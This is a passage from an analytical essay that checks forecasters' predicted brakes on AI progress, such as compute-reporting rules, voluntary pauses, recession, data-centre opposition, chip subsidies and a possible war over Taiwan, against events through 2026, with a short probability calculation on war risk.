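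Rules for American and European developers have mostly required them to disclose information or manage risks. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. xAI's Grok 4 used about five times that much, but President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, before the model's release. Even if the order had still applied, xAI could have reported the run and continued. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI finds that even Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has trained a model above that level. Developers may have spent time and money on compliance, but the EU threshold hasn't stopped them from building larger models.

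Voluntary restraint had little effect either. An open letter in spring 2023 called for a six-month pause, but no leading company announced one. Anthropic later withheld its Mythos model from the public, but a developer can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which could have slowed AI by reducing the money available for research. Yet Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in September at about $65 billion, far above the $38 billion that *AI 2027* had forecast for the largest AI company that month. Revenue might have been even higher without the suspension.

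### Recession and investment

XPT team 336 wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over, and technology companies did go through a downturn in 2022. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by those companies, fell by about a third that year, and Meta and other large firms laid off thousands of workers. But the cost of the largest training run rose tenfold over the next few years, so this is not a good example of a downturn delaying AGI.

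Cotra had responded to the same slump by lowering her estimate of the odds of a billion-dollar training run by 2025. The estimates in Poleg's chart are consistent with that adjustment, but they don't show that the slump caused the lower spending. Developers may have spent less on single runs because they found cheaper ways to improve their models, or because they couldn't get enough chips.

Companies spend far more on AI infrastructure than on any single training run. The largest data centre that Epoch AI has identified, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has as much computing power as 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This supports the part of XPT team 340's reasoning that suggested total spending might rise a great deal while each experiment stayed fairly small.

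This spending has become more concentrated. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of them earn large profits from other businesses, which could help them keep building through an ordinary recession. But if investors lost faith in AI and two or three of these companies cut spending at the same time, the effect would be much larger than in 2022. The crash that many LEAP panelists warned about hasn't happened, so nobody has seen how one would affect AI research.

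### Public backlash

In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. This backlash affected one industry's use of AI but didn't stop developers from training new models.

Opposition to data centres could affect AI development more directly. Residents in many parts of the United States have objected to the noise, the water use and the risk of higher electricity bills, and developers have delayed or abandoned some projects. A company that loses one site can often build elsewhere, so the value of the blocked projects overstates the loss of computing power. Training compute has grown without an obvious break, but this is weak evidence about the future because a data centre takes years to plan and build. A site that residents blocked in 2026 would mostly have trained models in 2028 or later.

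### State programmes and the race with China

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in the summer of 2022, as the XPT was starting. The act set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. Most production is still in Taiwan, so XPT team 339 may yet be right that moving it could take decades. The subsidies are also small next to the companies' own spending. All $39 billion would pay for only slightly more than the New Carlisle data centre, and the government is paying it out over several years.

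The programme may matter more as insurance against a war that stops Taiwan's factories. Even a few working factories in Arizona could then reduce the delay to AI, but they make little difference to its pace while Taiwan keeps exporting chips.

Both governments have also made it easier to get land and power for data centres, which probably helped some companies build sooner. Nobody has launched the Manhattan-style project that XPT team 337 imagined. In *AI 2027*, China merges its leading AI projects in 2026, but this has not happened.

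The rivalry with China is easy to document; for example, the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI plan. It is much harder to show that the rivalry makes companies build faster. OpenAI and Anthropic had $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July 2026, so they and their suppliers had a strong commercial reason to expand, and each American company also had several American rivals. Geopolitical racing changed the pace only if spending or research would have been lower without a Chinese competitor, which company accounts don't show.

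Racing may also have sped up AI indirectly, by discouraging regulation. Some LEAP panelists expected competition with China to have this effect, and the weak rules of the past four years fit that prediction. They also fit a simpler explanation, that many American politicians wanted few rules anyway.

### A war that hasn't happened

China held large military drills around Taiwan in August 2022, during the XPT, and has held several more since. It hasn't invaded or blockaded the island, and TSMC has kept supplying the chips behind the growth in training compute. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East don't test the forecasters' main concern, because neither region makes the most advanced AI chips.

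Four years of peace and rapid progress are weak evidence against a warning about war. Suppose that at the start of 2023 one forecaster gave a 25% chance of trouble over Taiwan by 2030, and another gave 5%. If the risk is the same every year for seven years, the first forecaster expects a chance of about 4% a year and the second about 0.7%. The chance of four quiet years is then

- for the first forecaster, 0.96⁴ = 85%;
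- for the second, 0.993⁴ = 97%.

Both forecasters expected peace so far, so someone who first found them equally credible should now favor the second only slightly, with a weight of 53% to the first's 47%. The first forecaster should still put the chance of trouble in the remaining three years at about 12%.

That calculation covers only whether a war will happen. Samotsvety also expected trouble over Taiwan to make early AGI much less likely. The peace so far doesn't test that expectation, because the fast progress since 2023 happened while the factories were running.

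Progress in AI changes how much a future war would matter, but in two opposite ways. If AGI is nearer than the forecasters thought, a war in 2028 would have less time to delay it and might come too late. But developers now use far more computing power than they did in 2022, so they would have more to lose if the supply of new chips stopped. They could keep using the chips they already own, so a blockade might slow the growth of training runs for years without stopping work on better algorithms.
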